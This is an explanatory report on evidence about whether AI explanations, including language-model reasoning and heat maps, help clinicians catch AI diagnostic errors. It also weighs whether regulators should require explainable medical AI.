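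*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for written reasoning. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, using a short description and a scan of each. Some worked alone. The rest saw output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis.

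Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong advice hardly support this. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with a single diagnosis. With a list of five diagnoses, they followed the top one 80% of the time. GPT-4 got only four or five of the 20 cases wrong in the step-by-step and single-diagnosis forms, so these rates are very rough.

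Some of the gain probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect when all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong, although this comparison leaves out the cases where the form mattered most. Step-by-step reasoning still came out ahead after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. Written reasoning may well help radiologists use good advice, but there is little sign here that it helps them notice when the advice is wrong.

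Other recent experiments are less encouraging. Xu and colleagues (2026) tested AI explanations for skin disease diagnosis on clinicians and lay people. Clinicians' accuracy improved by 17.7% with a language model's explanations and by 25.8% with the AI's prediction alone, according to Digital Health Insights, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Clinicians were much harder to persuade than lay people when an explanation conflicted with their own judgement. The lay participants, who judged whether moles were cancerous, mostly deferred to the AI. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the explanations raised their confidence even when the model was wrong.

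More persuasive explanations don't seem to help people catch AI errors. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), which didn't study clinicians, found that such explanations left average accuracy unchanged. People relied more on the AI's predictions, and this reliance grew at least as much when the predictions were wrong as when they were right.

Trials of doctors using chatbots also give some indirect evidence. If doctors could reliably tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, a doctor with a model should outperform the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in which this didn't clearly happen. In the first, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In the second, it improved their decisions about patient care, but they didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In the third, by Everett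 and colleagues (2026), AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion, but doctors with AI again didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

### When the explanation marks a scan

Most research on clinicians and explanations concerns medical images. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, most of them heat maps or similar. The results look good until one gets to safety:

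| What researchers measured | Studies | Positive effect | Mixed or no effect | Negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 8 | 1 |
| Accuracy or decisions | 34 | 23 | 10 | 1 |
| Resistance to wrong AI advice | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

These counts probably overstate the benefit of explanations. Nearly two thirds of the studies involved ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% as being at high risk of bias. Some also compared explained AI with no AI, which doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the AI's predictions. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes they prompted were wrong.

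A team led by Sarah Jabbour tested whether heat maps would help clinicians spot a biased model. The researchers asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with an ordinary model and some with a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians saw heat maps with the predictions.

Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. The heat maps therefore recovered about two of the 11 lost points, but this could be chance, since the margin of error runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. They might have helped somewhat, but they almost certainly didn't recover all the lost accuracy.

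The explanations failed even though the heat maps exposed the model's fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians may not have understood what this meant, as Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of them were unaware that a model could be systematically biased.

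Another American experiment compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-rays. The 220 participants, who were radiologists and other physicians, each read eight X-rays with advice from a supposed AI, which was wrong about two of them. Some participants saw boxes around the important areas of the X-ray, and others saw a typical example of the suggested disease to compare with it. Three radiologists had made the explanations by hand to imitate a very good system.

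When the advice was right, physicians were 92.8% accurate with boxes and 85.3% with examples. When it was wrong, physicians with either kind of explanation got about three quarters of the cases wrong. Their accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with examples, a difference that could easily be chance. Taken at face value, these figures mean that boxes give higher overall accuracy unless the AI errs in more than 75% of cases. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

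Ud Din and colleagues describe a similar result in an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions. Neither heat maps nor heat maps with added numerical details reduced reliance on the AI's wrong suggestions. They also cite eye-tracking research in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

Some experiments find that explanations improve accuracy. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to X-rays with and without disease, was 79.1% with AI that gave no explanations and 83.8% with AI that did. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the benefit seems to have come from fewer false alarms, which would spare healthy people further tests.

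### Confidence, trust and time

Clinicians can become more confident without becoming more accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 116 clinicians tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with an AI's diagnoses, and finally with both diagnoses and explanations that named the suspicious features and outlined them on the image.

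Clinicians' balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they saw the AI's diagnoses, and then only to 73.2% when they also saw its explanations, which wasn't a significant change. Between the second and third phases, when the explanations were added, the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the AI by 18%. They also agreed with the AI's wrong diagnoses slightly more often, 67.9% of the time instead of 63%, though this could be chance. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so practice may explain some of the extra confidence.

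*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a later experiment on the same task, had a more positive result. Explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists diagnosing 16 images by a statistically significant 2.8 percentage points, compared with AI that gave no explanations. The two experiments suggest that detailed explanations of skin lesions improve accuracy only slightly, if at all.

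Explanations don't always increase clinicians' trust either. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* found a clear link between explanations and greater trust in four of seven imaging studies. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that some clinicians sharply lost trust in an AI after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was performing as well as expected. Ten of the studies described clinicians relying too heavily on the AI or using it to confirm what they already thought.

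In the 2024 melanoma experiment, clinicians trusted the AI's uncertain predictions as much as its confident ones, even when the screen showed which were which. In principle, this information should help clinicians decide when to trust the AI.

Explanations can speed clinicians up or slow them down. In the chest X-ray experiment with 220 physicians, those who saw boxes spent about four seconds less on the advice than those who saw example images. They also sided with the AI faster, whether or not it was right, so they probably saved some of that time by checking less. Written explanations tend to take longer, which is worthwhile only if clinicians use the extra time to check the advice. In the 2026 experiment, persuasive explanations lengthened decisions without improving accuracy. Physicians with GPT-4 also took longer to decide on patient care, but they made better decisions.

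### When explanations help

Explanations seem most useful when clinicians can check them against something other than the AI. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists assessed how far cancers had spread. Explanations of individual lesions let them verify each lesion and notice local mistakes, but didn't help them evaluate how the AI had combined the lesions into a cancer stage.

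Asking clinicians to compare alternatives also looks promising, because a doctor who has to weigh two diagnoses can't simply accept one. Ud Din and colleagues found only two studies in which explanations clearly helped clinicians resist wrong advice. In one, 10 clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%.

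But there is little evidence that one kind of explanation is better than another. The review's largest study of counterfactual images had 118 non-expert participants, and its main results concerned understanding, trust and satisfaction. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from all fields and found that the type of explanation made no significant difference. In comparisons with 7,706 participants, people performed only slightly better with explained AI than with unexplained AI. Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true average may be smaller still. Haag's broad categories could hide an effect specific to medicine, but showing one would require larger medical trials.

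More detailed explanations can hinder clinicians. In a breast cancer study that Ud Din and colleagues rate as relatively reliable, 28 clinicians understood the AI's output less well and became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. The simplest version, without detailed explanations, worked best.

Knowledge of the medical task probably helps clinicians judge an explanation. In the 2024 melanoma experiment, clinicians with more experience of examining skin lesions under magnification gained slightly more from explanations. Those who rarely did this had the highest accuracy with plain AI and lost the most when explanations were added. However, *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites research in which explanations supported less experienced staff and helped with ambiguous cases. Both findings could be true, since junior doctors may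 learn a lot from good explanations but also be the least able to recognise bad ones.

Training clinicians in AI is a less certain remedy. The biased-model experiment suggests that they should at least learn that models can be systematically wrong. But Chanda, Wies and colleagues cite a study in which flawed advice from a language model reduced the accuracy of doctors who had received AI training. Practice at catching the mistakes of the product they use might work better than a general course.

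There is little direct evidence on how time pressure affects clinicians' ability to catch AI errors. The chest X-ray experiment, for example, didn't reproduce the time pressure of real radiology. Checking a citation or comparing two diagnoses takes time, so these methods should suit a planned cancer consultation better than an emergency. FDA similarly holds that clinicians making urgent decisions can't properly review the basis for a recommendation. More time alone, however, wouldn't help a doctor who didn't know what to look for.

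### From test cases to hospitals

Most of these results come from written cases, or vignettes, and may not carry over well to hospitals. Participants know they are in a study, and no patient suffers if they are wrong. They also can't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, which might help a doctor in a hospital catch an AI's mistake.

Experiments also contain far more wrong advice than a hospital should tolerate. A quarter of the advice in the chest X-ray experiment was wrong, and half of the AI predictions in Jabbour's experiment came from the biased model. Under the formula, explanations can more easily raise average accuracy when a product errs in 3% of cases. But a radiologist who has seen the software get 200 scans in a row right may stop checking its explanations. None of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review followed clinicians for long enough to show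 whether this happens.

Only four of those studies tested explained AI with real or nearly real patients, and their results conflict. In one, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions and heat maps while assessing real chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. Another study found that diagnosis improved significantly at three medical centres.

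Ud Din and colleagues found that none of the studies measured patient outcomes. Their search ended in November 2025 and covered only imaging, but none of the more recent experiments described here measured outcomes either. To show that explanations help patients, a trial would need to compare clinicians who use AI with explanations to clinicians who use the same AI without them.

A trial to test whether explanations reduce misdiagnoses would have to be very large. Suppose an AI misdiagnoses 5% of patients, clinicians follow half of those errors, and explanations prevent a fifth of the resulting mistakes. The share of patients misdiagnosed because their doctor followed the AI would fall from 2.5% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need roughly 14,000 patients in each group. They would need even more to detect a change in deaths or serious harm.

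## Should regulators require explanations at all?

Requiring an explanation for every output of every medical AI system would be hard to justify at present, mainly because regulators have no agreed way to check whether an explanation is true. Narrower duties are easier to justify, such as requiring an interpretable model when software is used to ration scarce treatment. Researchers disagree about whether clinical AI has to be explainable. Blackman and Veerapen searched six databases in May 2024 for peer-reviewed arguments on the question and sorted the 34 publications they found into those for and those against. They found no consensus, and no movement towards one over the six years the publications span.

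Some follow the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues, who want to add "explicability" to the four established principles of medical ethics: respecting autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and acting justly. Others follow the philosopher Alex John London, who thinks accuracy matters more than explainability. Blackman and Veerapen mostly side with London, concluding that no argument so far shows that explainability is necessary, as long as a clinician makes the decision.

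### Arguments for a requirement

Doctors often have information about a patient that the software lacks. Suppose a program puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 60%, but the doctor knows the patient has just had a seizure, which can raise lactate for a while without any infection. The doctor can't tell how much to discount the score without seeing how much lactate contributed to it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from American courts. COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to account for that themselves, and many may not know that they need to.

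Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor who has other grounds for a decision can weigh an unexplained output alongside them, while a doctor who has none can't assess an explanation either. They compare AI to clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors use them and set them aside when a patient's case calls for it. The comparison shows that doctors can use unexplained software responsibly. But the seizure example fits neither of their cases, because the doctor has relevant knowledge but can use it to correct the score only if they know what the score depends on.

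A second argument is that people need explanations to trace errors and bias. The usual example is a model that treated asthma as protection against severe illness in pneumonia patients. Hospitals had been giving asthmatic patients more intensive care, so fewer of them died. Testing the model's accuracy on the same hospitals' records wouldn't have revealed a problem, since its predictions about asthmatic patients were correct there. The model would be dangerous if a hospital used it to decide who needed intensive care.

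London objects that the model wasn't biased, because it correctly predicted who would die under the usual care. He argues that with data on each patient's treatment, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. That seems right, but somebody first has to notice that the data don't suit the decision, and this is easier with a model that people can read. Blackman and Veerapen add that an explainable system learns from the same biased data as a black box. Explanations therefore don't remove bias, but they may still help people find it.

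Simple models also make it easier to catch mistakes in the data that staff enter. Rudin points out that COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if staff get 1% of entries wrong, over half of all forms will contain an error. For *n* entries and an error rate *p*, the chance of at least one error is:

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 73% for 130 entries, 20% for 22 and 3% for three. The figures for a sepsis score might be lower, because hospital software takes many readings directly from machines and many errors wouldn't change the result. But a nurse who adds up three items by hand has a fair chance of spotting a wrong one.

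Some writers in the review say that patients can't contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it, and that a doctor sued for following an unexplained output would struggle to defend doing so. Others reply that a court would learn more from the training data, the test results and an independent audit than from a post-hoc explanation. They also say that negligence depends on whether the doctor acted reasonably, which doesn't require knowing how the software works.

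Blackman and Veerapen accept the argument about contesting decisions when software decides alone, and conclude that European fundamental rights rule out black boxes in those cases. But they complain that many authors confuse unexplained AI with automated decisions, or assume that a doctor who uses AI relies on nothing else. The distinction is sound in principle but less sharp in practice, because doctors in experiments have often followed wrong AI advice, with or without explanations.

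### Arguments against

London mainly argues that medicine already relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood because it works in trials, although its mechanism is uncertain. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible from women with cancer, on the theory that this made recurrence less likely, until clinical trials showed it was false. London concludes that testing should decide whether doctors use a system. Blackman and Veerapen cite an estimate that up to two thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms.

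One weakness of the comparison with drugs is that a drug's trial results usually carry over to a new hospital better than a model's do. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during training, but couldn't grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) adds that medicine doesn't treat all its tools like drugs. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the operator has to control the ways the machine can fail. A diagnosis of "cause unknown" also shows that the doctor doesn't know the cause, whereas a score of 60% looks the same whether the model relied on lactate or on a clerical code.

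Cinà and colleagues also see no need to choose between testing and explanation. They argue that developers should test every system thoroughly, and that whether a system needs an explanation is a separate question. A tool that reconstructs images in the background may not need one, while a tool that predicts complications might. Developers could also make trials more efficient by using explanations to discard implausible models beforehand.

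Another objection is that post-hoc explanations reassure people without informing them. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", meaning that users wrongly believe they understand the model. Changing a few pixels can produce a quite different explanation. After an accident, the explanation could mislead an investigator about what went wrong. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021). They recommend rigorous validation, on both the developer's own data and outside data, and caution against requiring explainability.

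Cinà and colleagues answer that every technology has failure modes. Researchers often misuse p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, but that isn't a good reason to abandon significance testing. The comparison is less helpful for a legal requirement, because a regulator can recalculate a p-value and check it against an agreed threshold but can't do either with a heat map. Their point that the type of data matters is more persuasive. A doctor can judge whether it makes sense for a model to rely on a patient's blood glucose, but can't be sure what about a highlighted kidney influenced the model's output.

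Even Cinà and colleagues think the methods may not be mature enough for hard requirements. They would let companies choose a method but require them to justify the choice. Rudin, the best-known advocate of interpretable models, is more critical of post-hoc explanations. She argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would itself be an interpretable model, so nobody would need the black box. Hardly anyone in this dispute therefore defends a rule that any post-hoc explanation would satisfy.

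### What a requirement could cost in accuracy

How much a requirement would reduce accuracy depends partly on whether interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes. Rudin says they often can when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age or blood pressure. A model with three short rules, based on age, sex and past offences, predicts reoffending in one Florida county about as well as COMPAS. In medicine, Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke prediction model that is as readable as an ordinary clinical score and as accurate as the best machine-learning methods.

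Blackman and Veerapen counter with a mathematical argument. Interpretable models are a subset *I* of all possible models *F*, so if *A(f)* is the accuracy of a model *f*, then:

$$\max_{f \in I} A(f) \le \max_{f \in F} A(f)$$

The best interpretable model can be as accurate as the best model overall, but it cannot be more accurate. There may be no gap between them, though, and developers don't find the best possible model anyway. Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, in which the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Because her team could interpret the results, they found faulty records and false assumptions, and their most accurate final models were simple ones.

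When there is a trade-off, a developer can make it explicit. Rudin describes methods that search for the model with the lowest value of:

$$\text{error}(f) + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

Here the error is the share of training cases that the model gets wrong, the size is its number of rules, and λ is how much accuracy the developer would give up to have one rule fewer. Suppose a model with five rules gets 12% of cases wrong and one with 15 rules gets 10% wrong. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 0.17 and 0.25, so the shorter model has the lower total and is the better choice. If λ is 0.001, they are 0.125 and 0.115, so the longer model is better. A regulator that required interpretable models would be choosing something like λ on patients' behalf, and nobody has worked out what it should be.

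For scans and genetic sequences, Babic and colleagues expect a larger loss, because simple models handle such complex data poorly. Even more may be lost with language models. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that tested MAI-DxO, a system that uses language models to imitate a panel of doctors, on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier paper on the system, describes how the AI or the physician starts with a short summary and has to ask a separate "gatekeeper" model for every further detail.

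Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. If these figures held in hospitals, a rule that kept such a system out would result in 47 fewer correct diagnoses for every 100 patients with very hard cases.

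The real loss would probably be smaller. The cases were simulated, the physicians worked alone, and the study didn't include the specialist teams who would normally see such patients. It also didn't measure whether patients would have fared better. Microsoft plans to compare MAI-DxO with physicians on actual patients at a Boston hospital, which should give a better estimate.

Whether an explanation requirement would exclude MAI-DxO depends on how strict it is. The system could easily meet a duty to supply reasons, because language models can write reasons for any diagnosis. It might well fail a duty to prove that those reasons reflect how it reached the diagnosis, since nobody can yet prove this reliably for a language model. A weak requirement would therefore barely change accuracy or safety, but a strict one might deny patients a much better diagnosis. Some loss of accuracy can still be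 worth accepting. Microsoft's cost-optimised version scored 81% on the hard cases, and a hospital might reasonably accept a score two points lower from a model it could inspect.

### How a mandate could only make products look safer

Suppose a law requires sepsis software to be "explainable" but sets no further requirements. A company already sells software that uses a neural network. Replacing it with an interpretable model could take a year, but a programmer could add a SHAP chart in a week or two with free software. The company shows the chart to 15 doctors, who find it clear, and the assessor accepts this as evidence that the software is explainable. Nobody checks the chart against the model. Some months later, the software gives a very sick patient a low risk score because a test result is missing, but the chart attributes the score to normal blood pressure. The doctor finds this plausible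 and doesn't start treatment. After the patient dies, the company's lawyers point out that the doctor had an explanation and could have overruled the software.

The company has complied with the law throughout, and the requirement may have made things worse, since the doctor might have been more suspicious of a number given without an explanation. Rudin wrote in 2018 that it wasn't clear whether an explanation under EU data protection law had to be accurate, complete or faithful. She also observes that companies profit from opaque models without necessarily being responsible for the quality of each prediction. Noë and colleagues note that medicine's usual ways of holding people to account, such as liability and professional standards, focus on physicians rather than on the technology they use.

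A chart wouldn't always count against the doctor. A court might take a plausible explanation as evidence that it was reasonable to follow the software. Still, a doctor shouldn't have to rely on that. Existing rules are vulnerable at different steps:

| Rule | How clear the duty is | A cheap way to comply | Check on faithfulness | Who may bear the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, from 2028 | Vague: "sufficiently transparent" | Longer instructions or an added chart | A notified body may check, but doesn't have to | The clinician, though product liability law also covers the manufacturer |
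| US fourth criterion for decision support | Fairly clear, but only in guidance | A summary and a list of key variables | None before sale | Mostly the doctor, whose review replaces FDA's |
| French Public Health Code | Vague: no definition of "explainable" | A general account of the algorithm | None specified | Left to general liability law |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Vague: "within technically feasible limits" | A general explanation plan | None specified | Unsettled, but courts may look at what the company gave clinicians |
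| GDPR, as the EU's highest court reads it | Fairly clear: the procedure "actually applied" | A short counterfactual | An authority or court, if the patient complains | The hospital, if it gives a poor explanation |

The AI Act could improve the most, because technical standards could still define what counts as a sufficient explanation and how to test for it. The US criterion is the most worrying at the last step, because a misleading list of key variables undermines the only check. The GDPR has the best wording, but it seldom applies when a doctor makes the decision.

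### What regulators could require instead

Most critics of an explanation mandate want stricter rules of another kind. The main options catch different errors, and none of them catches everything:

| Requirement | What it can catch | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Harm in real use, including from misleading explanations | Rare errors, and changes after the trial | Years of work and often thousands of patients |
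| Monitoring after sale | Falling accuracy, and hospitals where the model does badly | Errors that nobody discovers | Staff time to establish the correct diagnoses |
| Disclosure of data and limits | Use on patients unlike those in the tests | Errors in a single case | Little for the company, but somebody has to read it |
| Uncertainty estimates | Doubtful individual results | Confident mistakes | Extra reviews by clinicians |
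| Interpretable models | Implausible rules and data-entry errors | Bad rules that look sensible | Possibly accuracy, especially for scans |
| Explanations for assessors only | Some shortcuts, before patients are at risk | Errors at the bedside | Assessors with the skill to test them |

Babic and colleagues favour well-designed clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices. A trial tests the product as clinicians use it. If a heat map misleads radiologists, their results will suffer, and the trial can detect this even if nobody has measured the heat map's faithfulness. But trials are slow, and companies update their models often. Cinà and colleagues also warn that trial patients may differ from those in ordinary practice.

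Monitoring can fill some of that gap. Suppose a company promises that its software detects 90% of sepsis cases, and a hospital finds that it missed 20 of the last 100. If the software still detected 90% of cases, the chance of it missing at least 20 would be only about one in 500. A hospital with 200 cases a year would need six months to collect this evidence, and some patients would come to harm in the meantime. It would also have to identify the missed cases, which is easier for sepsis than for a slow-growing tumour.

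Apart from interpretable models, uncertainty estimates are the only item in the table that helps a doctor with an individual patient. Suppose software reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong, 30 of them among the 100 scans it is least sure about. Sending those 100 to a second radiologist would give the hospital a chance to catch 30 errors. The second radiologist wouldn't see the other 20, because the software was more confident about those scans, and a model that relies on a shortcut can be confident and wrong. In research that Cinà and colleagues cite, uncertainty estimates didn't reliably detect patients whose records were unlike the training data.

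The stronger of Rudin's two proposals for promoting interpretable models would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that a version of this rule that puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box would keep black boxes out of nearly all such decisions. However, nobody can prove that no good interpretable model exists, only that people have tried and failed to build one. Rudin concedes that applying her rule too broadly could discourage companies from taking part where machine learning would help.

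Her weaker proposal looks more practical. A company that introduces a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A hospital might then learn that a neural network detects 88% of sepsis cases and a short scoring rule detects 86%, with the same number of false alarms, and decide for itself which to use. A company could build a poor scoring rule to make its network look good, so an assessor should be able to ask for a better attempt. The comparison would take a few weeks, and no accurate product would have to leave the market.

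Regulators could also limit a strict explainability requirement to decisions where fairness matters most. Babic and colleagues oppose a general requirement, but if software decided which patients got scarce dialysis machines, they would use interpretable models from the start, even at some loss of accuracy. A patient refused dialysis needs to know that the same rules applied to everyone, whereas a patient with an irregular heartbeat mostly needs the software to detect it.

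Regulators could instead require explanations only for developers and assessors, who have the time and skill to test them. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanation methods can help people understand a model in general, and object mainly to using them for individual patients. Under that rule, the doctor with the seizure patient would still have an unexplained score of 60%. Babic and colleagues suggest letting users change the inputs and run the model again, so the doctor could try a normal lactate reading. This avoids a separate explanation that could be wrong, but the doctor would have to think of the right input to change.
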